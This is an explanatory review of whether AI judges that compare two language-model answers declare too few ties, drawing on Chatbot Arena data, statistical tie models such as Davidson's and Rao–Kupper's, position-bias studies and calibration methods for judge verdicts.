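# Whether AI judges declare too few ties and give verdicts the answers do not support

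## How AI judges compare answers and what a tie can mean

An AI judge is a language model that assesses answers from other language models or its own. Developers use such judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because an open request, such as one for a travel blog post, has no answer key that a simple program could check against. The judge usually reads a question and two answers, A and B, and decides that A is better, B is better, or the two tie. Human raters who compare answers declare ties fairly often. Developers rank models by the judges' verdicts and train new models on them, so it matters whether AI judges declare too few ties and pick winners that the answers do not support.

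Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) set out the method in a form that later studies still follow, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their prompt instructs the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a letter code: A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. The prompt does not define how close two answers must be to count as a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a template with the same three codes.

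Other studies define ties more narrowly or leave them out. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, told their judge to declare a tie when both answers cite the same sources and offer nearly identical information. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines pairwise judging as selecting one of two answers, which rules out ties.

### Where the verdicts go

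Comparisons between answers can be used to rank models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the replies. The site ranks models from these human votes, and AI judges can supply the same kind of vote automatically. A tie counts as evidence in such a ranking. Under Elo, the rating system from chess, a model's rating changes by K(y − E) after each comparison, where y is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a tie, 0 for a loss), E is the result that the current ratings predict, and K is a fixed step size. A model with a 200-point lead has E ≈ 0.76, so a tie lowers its rating by about 0.26K points and raises its rival's by the same amount.

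That arithmetic treats a tie between two answers as a sign that the two models are equally good, which is doubtful. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four rating systems on three sets of human votes. The systems predicted outcomes, including ties, 1–3% better in relative terms when ties did not change the ratings. Ties were more common on very easy and highly objective questions, where most models give similar answers.

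Judges also pick the best of several answers from one model to the same question, which is called best-of-N selection. This requires a single winner, so a tie leaves the choice undecided.

The remaining use is preference training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, in which developers record which answers people prefer, train a reward model on those records to score any answer, and then adjust the language model towards higher-scoring answers. An AI judge can replace the people or the reward model. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, note that in this kind of training, and in best-of-N selection, the judge often compares subtly different answers from one capable model. A tie is most plausible in these comparisons.

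Everything so far assumes pairwise judging, in which the judge sees both answers together. In pointwise judging, the judge scores each answer alone, say from 1 to 10, and a tie is two equal scores. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (10 systems make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950), whereas pointwise judging needs only one score per answer. They also note that separate scores can miss subtle differences and tend to shift when someone replaces the judge model. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to preference collection, while reward modelling and grading against a rubric rely on pointwise scores.

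The two formats can give very different numbers of ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that pointwise scoring left 66.5% of comparisons tied. When the researchers showed 7,000 pairs side by side to OpenAI's GPT-5, with a tie option, it almost always picked a winner. A tie rate therefore depends on the format as well as the judge.

### What one tie label can hide

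A tie can mean that the answers are equal on the quality being judged. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built such pairs by copying an answer and adding source labels or other citation-like elements to the copy, without changing the substance. A tie is the correct verdict for these pairs, but under a plain prompt GPT-5.5 chose the decorated copy 85.8% of the time on one set of 200. Such a choice is an *unsupported verdict*, in which the judge names a winner between answers that do not differ on the quality being judged. Readers may value visible sources, and Zhao and colleagues accept that in some tasks the display of evidence is part of the quality, so the criterion must be fixed before two answers can be called equal.

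How often an AI judge declares a tie can depend on the criterion it is given. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same advertisement at different points in the same answer and asked human annotators and AI judges to compare the versions. For advertisements without a sponsorship label, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro declared a tie on 91.1% of pairs when asked which version better preserved the usefulness of the rest of the answer, but on 1.8% when asked which version was better overall. Both figures are plausible, because moving the advertisement hardly changes the rest of the answer but does change the reading experience.

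A tie can also mean that a difference exists but is too small to matter. Ai and colleagues kept human ties as labels because a reader may notice that the advertisement has moved and not care. Zhao and colleagues have a comparable set of 100 pairs in which both answers are correct and one is somewhat more specific. Both of their annotators preferred the more specific answer in only one pair. A judge that always picks the more specific answer has detected a real difference, but people would not consider that difference a reason to prefer one answer.

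Some ties reflect the judge's own limits. In another 100 pairs from Zhao and colleagues, one answer lacks or weakens a necessary step in its chain of evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of them, so a tie on any of those 91 is a miss. The researchers could also induce such misses by instructing judges more and more firmly to ignore citations. The judges stopped favouring decorated answers but began to tie on pairs with a real gap, even while their accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer stayed at 93.0% or higher. Pushing a judge towards more ties is therefore not a safe fix on its own.

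Finally, both answers may be bad. Chatbot Arena has a separate button for this verdict, next to "tie". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) model the vote as "both are bad" when max(q_a, q_b) < r, where q_a and q_b are the qualities the voter perceives in the two answers and r is the lowest quality the voter accepts. This condition can hold even when q_a and q_b differ, so one answer can be clearly less bad than the other.

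Their data support keeping "tie" and "both are bad" as separate labels. Across 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that never changed, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat and the share of votes for a winner fell. If voters had used the two labels interchangeably, their shares would probably have moved together. Yet the judge prompts of Zheng and colleagues and of Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues offer only a single tie code, so a judge that rates both answers as worthless must either declare a tie or pick the less bad one.

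### Declared and imputed ties

All of this concerns *declared ties*, which the judge gives as its verdict in a single call. Many published tie rates also include *imputed ties*, which the protocol assigns. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so Zheng and colleagues ask twice, with the order swapped, and record a win only if the same answer wins both times. If the verdicts conflict, they record a tie, even though the judge may never have called the answers equal.

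One of their examples concerns business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 declared the first answer better because it was more detailed and covered more topics. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 preferred the other answer, which now came first, and gave the same reason. The pair was recorded as a tie, although GPT-4 had given two confident and incompatible verdicts. A judge that always chose the first answer would never declare a tie, yet every pair it judged would be recorded as one.

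The distinction affects how to read a high tie rate. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models comparing search results of differing relevance had tie rates from about 24% to over 45%. A tie here meant that the model reversed its verdict when the two passages were swapped. One passage in each pair was in fact better, so these ties show that the judges could not tell which. Feng and colleagues also query the judge in both orders, but they count conflicting verdicts as instability rather than as a tie.

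### Three claims and a worked example

The complaint that AI judges tie too rarely runs together three claims:

1. Judges declare ties less often than people do on the same comparisons.
2. Judges pick winners between answers that are equal.
3. These habits harm the models that developers train on the verdicts.

Any of these can be true without the others. A judge that spots arithmetic slips people overlook will correctly declare fewer ties than they do. A judge can also tie as often as people do and still give unsupported verdicts, if it declares ties on the wrong pairs. False winners may do far less damage to training when they fall on either side at random than when they always favour the longer answer.

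An invented example shows how the second case can arise. A person and an AI judge each give a verdict on the same 100 comparisons:

| | Judge: A better | Judge: B better | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: A better | 28 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Human: B better | 4 | 28 | 8 | 40 |
| Human: tie | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

The *tie rate* is the share of all comparisons that end in a tie. It is 20% for both the person and the judge, so the judge looks perfect on this measure.

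*Tie recall* is the share of human ties that the judge also calls ties, here 4 of 20, or 20%. *Tie precision* is the share of the judge's ties that are also human ties. It is also 20% here, but only because the judge and the person declare the same number of ties. A judge that assigned 20 ties at random among the 100 comparisons would match four human ties on average, so this judge places its ties no better than chance.

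Those last 16 verdicts are unsupported only if the person was right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) that a rater who finds more than one verdict reasonable usually has to submit just one, so the record hides the doubt. Feng and colleagues found that human raters contradicted themselves on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. A table like this can settle whether AI judges declare too few ties, but testing whether they give unsupported verdicts requires pairs that someone has independently established to be equal.

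Researchers often summarise such a table by dropping every comparison that either party called a tie. In the example, 64 comparisons remain and the two parties agree on 56 of them, or 87.5%. Suppose a second judge never declares a tie. It agrees with the person on 70 of the 80 pairs where the person chose a winner, and picks winners at random on the 20 the person called ties. Its agreement without ties is also 87.5%. A third judge that gives the same verdicts as the second on the 80 decided pairs, but correctly calls the other 20 ties, scores 87.5% too. The three scores are the same because the calculation leaves out the comparisons on which the judges differ.

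Counting ties helps only somewhat. Agreement over all 100 comparisons is 60% for the first judge, 70% for the second and 90% for the third, so the judge that never ties scores higher than the one that ties in the wrong places.

Published figures have the same gap. Zheng and colleagues' well-known 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts is based on 859 votes. With ties and order conflicts included, agreement was 66% on 1,343 votes, so the higher figure leaves out 36% of them. Part of the rise comes from having fewer labels, since two random judges agree a third of the time with three labels and half the time with two. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, agreement between two AI judges rises from 0.66 to 0.82 when ties are excluded.

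Judges with similar accuracy over all three labels can handle ties very differently. On the advertisements without a sponsorship label, Ai and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 matched the human verdict 50.3% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 49.9%, a difference within the margin of error. But GPT-5.4 declared a tie in 3.3% of the cases that humans judged to be ties, while Gemini-3.1-Pro did so in 38.2%.

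## How often people declare ties, and why

In public votes on chatbots, the share of ties ranges from about 11% to 40%, depending on the study and its counting method. Tang and colleagues found that roughly 30–40% of votes were ties in each of three datasets from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that read images. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that 20.4% of 1,374,996 Arena comparisons up to September 2024 were ties. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reports a median of 11.4%. Whether an AI judge that ties on 20% of comparisons declares too few therefore depends on which of these figures it is compared with.

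Part of the gap comes from how Lee's figure is calculated. It is a median over pairs of models, so each pair counts once however many votes it drew. It also covers only pairs with at least 200 votes for a winner. That filter favours lopsided pairs, because comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. In Lee's main analysis, the stronger model of the median pair took 82% of the votes for a winner. Among pairs where those votes split 60 to 40 or closer, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Only six of the 34 pairs in the main analysis were that close, so this figure probably comes from very few pairs.

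The "both are bad" button may also explain part of the 30–40% draw rate. Tang and colleagues sort votes into wins, losses and draws, but do not state where they put the "both are bad" votes. If they counted those votes as draws, the 30–40% includes people who thought both answers were bad, and the share who found the answers equally good is lower.

The tie rate for news summaries is near the lower end of the range. In the SummEval dataset, three experts and five crowdworkers scored machine-written summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) averaged each rater's four scores, compared summaries of the same article two at a time, and recorded a tie when the averages were equal. Across 1,000 pairs, 14.7% of the 8,000 verdicts were ties (15.9% for experts and 13.9% for crowdworkers).

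Zhang and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that both groups understood the tie option in the same way. But the raters did not choose ties, which were calculated from their scores. For example, a summary with scores of 5, 5, 3 and 3 ties with one that has four 4s, and one more point for fluency would break the tie. A finer scale would probably have produced fewer ties from the same opinions. Similar tie rates also do not mean similar verdicts. When the researchers predicted each rater's verdicts from the other raters' verdicts, they were right 68.9% of the time for crowdworkers and 43.7% for experts.

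### Why people declare draws

Tang and colleagues tested whether draws are a sign of equal ability by going through each dataset in chronological order. Before each vote, a rating system predicted the outcome from its current ratings, choosing a draw if the two models' expected scores were close enough. The system then used the vote to update its ratings. The researchers ran this once with all votes and once without updating the ratings after draws. In both runs, they scored the predictions on every vote, including draws.

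Leaving out draws made the predictions of all four systems slightly more accurate, by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry (a model in which the chance of winning depends on the difference in strength), 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. If draws were good evidence of equal ability, leaving them out should have made the predictions worse. Accuracy was low either way. On the search data, for example, Bradley–Terry went from 46.3% to 47.3%.

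Two checks support the result. Discarding the same number of updates at random brought no gain, so the improvement does not come from using less data. The researchers also varied how close two models had to be before the system predicted a draw, and leaving out draws improved the prediction of draws at every setting. Still, the test shows only that draws add little when a rating system treats them as evidence of equality. They might be useful in a system that handled them differently.

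To test whether the type of question affects how often people declare ties, Tang and colleagues sampled 3,000 votes on text models and had GPT-4.1 rate each question from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Questions rated 0 for difficulty were 1.37 times as likely as other questions to end in a draw, and those rated 0 for subjectivity, the most objective, were 1.35 times as likely. If other questions ended in a draw 35% of the time, for example, the easiest ones would do so about 48% of the time. Almost none of the other ratings made a significant difference, although the most subjective questions produced more wins and losses.

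Models could plausibly give similar answers to such questions, but Tang and colleagues did not check whether the answers in these draws were equivalent. A language model also assigned the difficulty and subjectivity labels, and the paper reports no comparison with human ratings.

Two studies differ on whether closely matched models draw more often. Tang and colleagues found almost no link between the gap in two models' ratings and the chance of a draw. The risk ratio fell only in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, to between 0.89 and 0.96. Lee found a clear link, with a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and how far its vote was from an even split. The results are easier to reconcile if most votes in the first study were between models of similar strength, since Lee's sample contains many lopsided pairs. Even so, Lee's tie rate nearly doubles between the typical pair and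 the close ones, a much larger change than Tang and colleagues saw anywhere.

Two models can be equal overall without giving equally good answers to each question. One may win every coding question and the other every request for a poem. Lee measured how much the results for the same two models varied between questions and found about 1.5 times as much variance on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of questions. A pair's tie rate therefore depends heavily on what people ask.

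### Two models of ties

Statisticians modeled ties in paired comparisons long before chatbots existed, and researchers have since built training losses on the same formulas. Ameli and colleagues restate the two classic versions. Both give each item a positive strength and compare items A and B using d, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's strength to B's. If the two are equally strong, d = 0, and if A is four times as strong as B, d ≈ 1.39.

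In Davidson's model, from 1970, a parameter v sets how readily people declare ties:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + v·e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = v·e^(−d/2) / (1 + e^(−d) + v·e^(−d/2))

B wins in the remaining cases. For equal items, the tie probability is v/(2 + v), so v = 0.5 gives 20% and v = 1 gives 33%. The ratio of A's wins to B's wins equals the ratio of their strengths for any value of v, so if this model is right, dropping ties leaves the relative strengths unchanged.

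Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, describes a person who perceives the difference between two items with some random error and declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold h:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − h)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + h))

The remainder is the tie probability, which for equal items is (e^h − 1)/(e^h + 1). A threshold of h ≈ 0.41 makes this 20%, the same as v = 0.5 in Davidson's model. The two models then diverge as the items become less equal:

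| Strength of A to B | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 40.0% / 20.0% / 40.0% | 40.0% / 20.0% / 40.0% |
| 4 to 1 | 66.7% / 16.7% / 16.7% | 72.7% / 13.0% / 14.3% |
| 16 to 1 | 84.2% / 10.5% / 5.3% | 91.4% / 4.6% / 4.0% |

At these settings, people pick a winner in 80% of comparisons between exactly equal items, because in Rao and Kupper's model random error usually pushes the perceived difference past the threshold. Someone with noisy perception cannot both recognise equality reliably and notice moderate differences. Raising the threshold, h, to about 2.2 makes people declare ties on 80% of equal pairs, but also on 67% of pairs in which one item is four times as strong as the other.

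Both statistical models assume that people are equally ready to declare ties whichever AI models they compare, but the Arena data do not support this. Ameli and colleagues found that the original versions' predictions of ties were off by more than 10%. They let the tie parameter vary between pairs of AI models by calculating it from a few numbers for each one. With ten numbers per AI model, the typical error in the predicted number of ties on held-out votes fell from 67.4 to 32.1 under Rao and Kupper's approach. With twenty, the error rose to 66.4 even though the fit to the votes used for estimation kept improving, a standard sign of overfitting.

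The results of Tang and colleagues suggest that the parameter v should also vary between questions. If a very easy question raises v for almost any two models, a tie on that question is weak evidence that the models are equally strong. There would then be no single human tie rate for an AI judge to match, so its tie rate has to be compared with that of people who judged the same answers under the same instructions.

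### Preferences between identical things

Because perception has random error, people will sometimes prefer one of two identical things. Sensory scientists test for this with a "placebo pair". They give a taster two samples of the same product without saying that they are identical, and the taster may choose either one or answer "no preference". Tasters often state a preference anyway. Researchers can use these answers as a baseline, because a vote on two different products is informative only to the extent that it departs from the vote on two identical ones.

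Taste tests are an imperfect comparison for text, because the palate adapts and a second sip can really taste different from the first, whereas a reader can put two copies of a paragraph side by side and see that they match. Two answers with the same content in different words are a closer parallel. A reader then has to judge whether the differences matter, and may pick a winner for reasons they would reject on a second reading. AI judges are therefore not alone in picking winners without good grounds, and a fair test would give people the same equal pairs.

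### When more than one verdict is reasonable

The ties discussed so far mean that a person sees no difference, or none that matters. People may also be unsure how to apply the criterion. One answer may be more thorough and the other easier to read, and a person asked which is "more helpful" could reasonably choose either. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where the criterion allows several valid readings, so a rater may consider more than one rating correct. The paper is the published version of their work on missing gold labels.

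Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every verdict the rater finds reasonable, instead of a single choice. With the usual options of A, B and tie, there are three possible single verdicts but seven possible response sets, such as "A or tie". A single choice therefore does not reveal whether the rater also found other verdicts reasonable, even when tie is an option. They prove that even when raters make no errors, single choices are enough to recover the response sets only if the options include a separate answer for every possible set.

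A person and an AI judge can agree on which verdicts are reasonable and still declare ties at different rates. Suppose that in 100 comparisons a person considers only a win reasonable in 50, only a tie reasonable in 10, and either verdict reasonable in 40. If the person declares a tie in three-quarters of those 40, the person's overall tie rate is 40%. An AI judge that classifies every comparison the same way but picks a winner in three-quarters of the 40 has a tie rate of 20%.

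Guerdan and colleagues show that such differences can mislead people who choose a judge. In the worst case across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judge selected by its agreement with single-choice ratings performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. The worked example in the earlier version of the paper also concerns toxic comments, so the size of the effect for ties is unknown.

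Zhang and colleagues prove that if people can vote only for A or B, no one can tell from the votes how often they would have declared a tie. If 60% choose A, the underlying opinions could be 60% for A and 40% for B with no ties, or 30% for A, 20% for B and 50% for a tie. Both produce the same votes if the people without a preference split between A and B in the same proportions as everyone else. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, the researchers assigned each true tie at random to A or B. Their method then underestimated the probability of a tie by about 0.1, and more data did not correct the error. The error disappeared when the simulated raters could declare ties.

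### What a human tie is worth as evidence

A tie label means that one person, under one set of instructions, did not choose a winner. For some purposes, that is enough information. For example, a judge meant to predict how visitors to Chatbot Arena will vote should reproduce their ties, whatever the reasons for them.

A single tie label is weak evidence that two answers are equal. Suppose that half the pairs in a collection are exactly equal, and that in the other half one answer is four times as strong as the other. With the settings in the table, Davidson's model gives a tie on 20% of the equal pairs and 16.7% of the unequal ones, so one person's tie raises the chance that the pair is equal from 50% to only 55%. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the chance rises to 61%. If three people independently declare ties, it rises to 63% under Davidson's model and 79% under Rao and Kupper's. Ties from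 three real raters would probably be weaker evidence than this, because an easy question can lead all three to declare a tie for the same reason.

A winner chosen by one person can also be wrong. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, yes-or-no decisions based on one rating per item differed from those based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items. Using three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested.

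Larger votes help, but it takes many votes to show that two answers are nearly equal. Lee estimates that detecting a real preference with 90% probability takes about 2.63/δ² votes that pick a winner, where δ is the distance from an even split. A true split of 55 to 45 has δ = 0.05 and needs about 1,050 votes. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side pulls the result towards an even split. Among the closer pairs in Lee's data, this reduced δ from 0.133 to 0.105, which raises the number of votes needed by about 60%. So if a hundred people divide evenly between two answers, there may still be a real preference that the vote is too small to detect.

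## Judges and people on the same comparisons

In an early and influential study, Zheng and colleagues compared AI judges with people on the same pairs of answers. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, and collected about 3,000 expert votes. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

The agreement rates, 85% without ties and 66% with them, do not show whether GPT-4 declared too few ties, because the study also counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. Such changes can be common. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 answered each first-turn question twice and GPT-4 compared the two answers. GPT-4's verdict depended on their order in 35% of cases.

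Many later collections leave ties out altogether. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gathered 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets to study 21 AI judges. Fourteen of the datasets contributed no pairs with a tied label. In the other three, all sets of human ratings, ties made up 22.5% of the pairs from MT-Bench, 26.2% from WebGPT and 28.6% from HelpSteer2. The researchers removed these ties before scoring the judges against the labels, so declaring a tie could only lower a judge's score.

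### Votes on search answers

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues kept the ties when they compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with people's votes on 5,103 single-question battles from Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. GPT-4.1 judged the same pairs of answers in random order. Visitors had voted for a tie in 20.5% of the battles and for "both are bad" in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 had a single tie option to cover both cases and chose it in 4.25% of the battles.

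The published counts also give a rough idea of where those ties fell. People chose a winner in 3,475 battles. GPT-4.1 chose the same winner in 2,298 of them and the opposite one in 1,102, which leaves about 75 that it called ties. It declared ties in 4.25% of all 5,103 battles, or about 217, so the other 142 or so fell among the roughly 1,628 battles in which people chose neither answer. GPT-4.1 therefore called a tie in about 9% of those battles (its tie recall). They account for about 65% of all the ties it declared (its tie precision), which is about twice the share expected by chance.

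The prompt probably explains some of this, because it allowed ties only between nearly identical answers with the same sources. Two search systems will often cite different pages, so a judge that follows this instruction literally has to pick a winner in many battles that a visitor would call even. Two bad answers can tie only if they are bad in the same way. The researchers also asked the judge to begin by explaining why each answer correctly answers the question, which does not encourage a verdict that both are wrong.

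The missing "both are bad" option can explain at most part of the difference between GPT-4.1 and the visitors, because visitors chose the ordinary tie almost five times as often as GPT-4.1 chose any tie. The strict definition of a tie in GPT-4.1's instructions might explain the whole difference, but the researchers did not run the same judge with a looser definition, so their result does not show whether it would still declare fewer ties than the visitors.

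Arguably, the judge should also declare more ties than the visitors, because visitors know what they wanted when they wrote the question. One visitor typed only "Potatoes" and received one answer about history and nutrition and another about cooking methods and varieties. The visitor preferred the second, but a judge could not have predicted that from the question, so a tie would have been a reasonable verdict for the judge.

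The study also tested a method that produces many more ties with the same model. GPT-4.1 lists the facts a good answer should contain, about 12.5 per battle, and checks which of them each answer supports. A program then scores each answer from these checks and records a tie when the scores differ by no more than 0.07. The researchers chose this threshold so that the method's verdicts on battles people had called ties would split about evenly between A, B and a tie, so the method finds about a third of human ties by design.

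Scoring facts picked the opposite winner from the visitor in 817 battles, compared with 1,102 for direct judging. The researchers attribute the difference to the small number of ties in direct judging. But scoring facts also agreed with visitors on fewer winners, 1,862 against 2,298. When both the visitor and the method chose a winner, scoring facts agreed with the visitor 69.5% of the time and direct judging 67.6%. The additional ties therefore replaced verdicts that agreed with visitors and verdicts that disagreed in nearly equal proportion, and did little to make the remaining verdicts more reliable.

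### Judges told to tie when unsure

Ai and colleagues gave their judges much more encouragement to tie. In the prompt, they told each judge to choose a tie if the difference was minor, subjective or unclear, and repeated that it should do so if it was uncertain which version was better. The form for human annotators offered a tie as one of three options, without this advice. If AI judges tie too rarely only because nobody has told them when to tie, this prompt should have made them tie at least as often as people.

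The researchers took 258 chatbot conversations and made four versions of each answer, with an advertisement before it, early in it, late in it or after it. Each answer's four versions form six pairs, which gave 1,548 comparisons. People and eight AI judges assessed every pair twice, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without. They answered six questions each time: which version reads more naturally, which makes the advertisement more visible, which better preserves the usefulness of the rest of the answer, which has the advertisement they would rather click, which seems more trustworthy, and which is better overall.

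The table gives the judges' tie rates and tie recall as percentages. The first number in each cell is for marked advertisements and the second is for unmarked ones. The rates for all six questions are averages of the published rates for each question.

| Judge | Tie rate, overall preference | Tie rate, helpfulness | Tie rate, all six questions | Tie recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 3.0 | 3.1 / 2.4 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
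| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 18.2 / 52.0 | 4.4 / 10.1 | 7.7 / 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.5 / 4.4 | 18.1 / 37.9 | 7.5 / 11.6 | 7.4 / 19.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.6 / 1.3 | 23.8 / 62.5 | 7.8 / 13.9 | 13.2 / 28.5 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 3.4 / 3.5 | 21.4 / 56.1 | 13.4 / 17.8 | 20.1 / 31.6 |
| Grok-4.1 | 2.1 / 1.8 | 49.5 / 84.6 | 16.0 / 19.1 | 22.4 / 35.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2.7 / 1.8 | 69.9 / 91.1 | 15.8 / 18.2 | 26.5 / 38.2 |
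| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.2 / 2.1 | 72.3 / 79.1 | 17.2 / 15.8 | 28.4 / 27.4 |

On overall preference, no judge declared a tie in more than 4.4% of comparisons, despite the instruction. On helpfulness, seven of the eight judges often declared ties, while GPT-5.4 almost never did.

The human tie rate follows from the judges' published accuracy and recall. A judge's accuracy is the average of its recall on the three human labels, weighted by how often people gave each label:

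accuracy = p_A·r_A + p_B·r_B + p_T·r_T

With marked advertisements, about 40% of the human verdicts were for A, 40% were for B and 20% were ties. These shares are calculated from the judges' results, because a judge's accuracy is the average of its recall on A, B and ties, weighted by how often people gave each verdict. GPT-5.4 matched 55.04% of the human verdicts for A, 63.29% of those for B and 3.57% of the ties, and its accuracy was 47.85%. Gemini-3.1-Pro's figures were 44.42%, 62.95% and 26.46%, with an accuracy of 48.14%. Only the 40/40/20 split fits both judges, and it also reproduces the accuracy of Llama-4-Maverick. The same calculation for unmarked advertisements gives 17% ties.

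By this standard, GPT-5.4 declared far too few ties, at about 3%. Gemini-3.1-Pro's tie rate was close to it, at 16% for marked advertisements and 18% for unmarked ones, but it declared ties in only 26.5% and 38.2%, respectively, of the comparisons that people had judged to be ties.

### The right number of ties in the wrong places

Gemini-3.1-Pro's average obscures its errors because they run in opposite directions. With unmarked advertisements, it declared ties on 91.1% of the helpfulness comparisons and matched the human verdict on 36.1%. If it tied as often on the held-out comparisons used for accuracy as on the full set, people tied on between about 27% and 45% of the helpfulness comparisons, and Gemini-3.1-Pro tied at least twice as often as people did. The lower bound assumes that whenever the judge picked a winner (8.9% of verdicts), people picked the same one, which leaves 27.2% of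 comparisons where both tied. The upper bound assumes that people tied whenever the judge picked a winner, which adds 8.9% to the 36.1% where both tied.

People called ties in 17% of their verdicts across all six questions, so they must have averaged about 12–15% on the five questions other than helpfulness. Gemini-3.1-Pro called ties less than 4% of the time on those five. At least two-thirds of the human ties it matched were on the helpfulness question, where it called nearly everything a tie.

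People may not have been right about helpfulness. The rest of the answer has the same wording in both versions, so someone who takes the question literally would declare a tie every time. People chose a winner in more than half of these comparisons, perhaps because an interruption makes the same text harder to use or because they let their general impression decide. On this question, it was mostly the AI judges that declared ties and people who picked winners with little basis.

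If a judge placed its ties at random, its tie recall would equal its tie rate. Gemini-3.1-Pro's recall was about 1.7 times that chance level for marked advertisements and 2.1 times for unmarked ones. GPT-5.4 was close to chance, with a tie rate of 3.1% and a recall of 3.6% on marked advertisements, and so was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 7.5% and 7.4%. Asking these two for more ties of the same kind would raise their tie rates without making the ties more accurate.

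Another result suggests that the judges should have declared more ties on overall preference. When Ai and colleagues swapped the order of the two versions, the judges changed their verdict on which was better in 25.3% of comparisons with marked advertisements and 32.9% of those with unmarked ones, averaged over the eight judges. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.4 on marked advertisements to 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on unmarked ones. Ties were too rare to explain most of these changes, so the judges usually named a winner both times and chose the version in the same position. They had instructions to declare a tie when uncertain, but a judge that sees the pair in only one order may not notice that its choice would change in the other.

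Human ties follow patterns that a model can learn. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the human verdicts from four-fifths of the conversations, with a tie as a third possible verdict alongside A and B. On the remaining conversations, its tie recall rose from 5.8% to 20.5% with marked advertisements and from 22.3% to 52.5% with unmarked ones. Its overall accuracy rose to 50.5% and 55.8% respectively, higher than any of the eight larger judges. A majority vote of those eight, with split votes counted as ties, reached 47.9% and 50.4%.

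Simply declaring more ties would normally have lowered the trained model's accuracy on the other labels. With marked advertisements, its recall on human verdicts for A rose from 20.2% to 49.4%, a larger gain than for ties, while its recall on B fell from 77.9% to 67.1%. Training mainly reduced a strong lean towards B. The model still missed four in five ties with marked advertisements, and its tie recall stayed below that of Gemini-3.1-Pro.

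### Fewer ties or larger differences

A judge may tie less often than people because it requires a smaller difference before naming a winner, or because it perceives larger differences. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical model that separates the two. Each pair of answers has a score Z, which is positive if people tend to favour B and negative if they tend to favour A. As in Rao and Kupper's model, people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is small enough, but the cutoff for favouring A can differ from the cutoff for favouring B. The judge has its own cutoffs, and its score is βZ plus an adjustment for features such as length. If β is greater than 1, the judge magnifies every difference that people perceive.

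For example, suppose people's cutoffs are −0.41 and 0.41, so that they declare ties on 20% of equal pairs and 16% of pairs with Z = 1. A judge with the same cutoffs and β = 3 declares ties on 20% of equal pairs but only 4% of pairs with Z = 1. A second judge, with β = 1 and cutoffs of −0.05 and 0.05, declares ties on about 2% of both. The two judges could have similar tie rates on a collection with few equal pairs, although only the second declares fewer ties than people do on equal pairs.

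If the model is right, developers can correct either fault without retraining the judge. They estimate how likely the judge is to give each verdict, from its output probabilities or from repeated calls, and then fit the cutoffs and β to a small set of human labels. Maia Polo and colleagues tried this with six judges on two datasets, one of them from Chatbot Arena, and the corrected verdicts agreed better with people. The method would help less with a judge whose probabilities carry little information about which pairs people find close.

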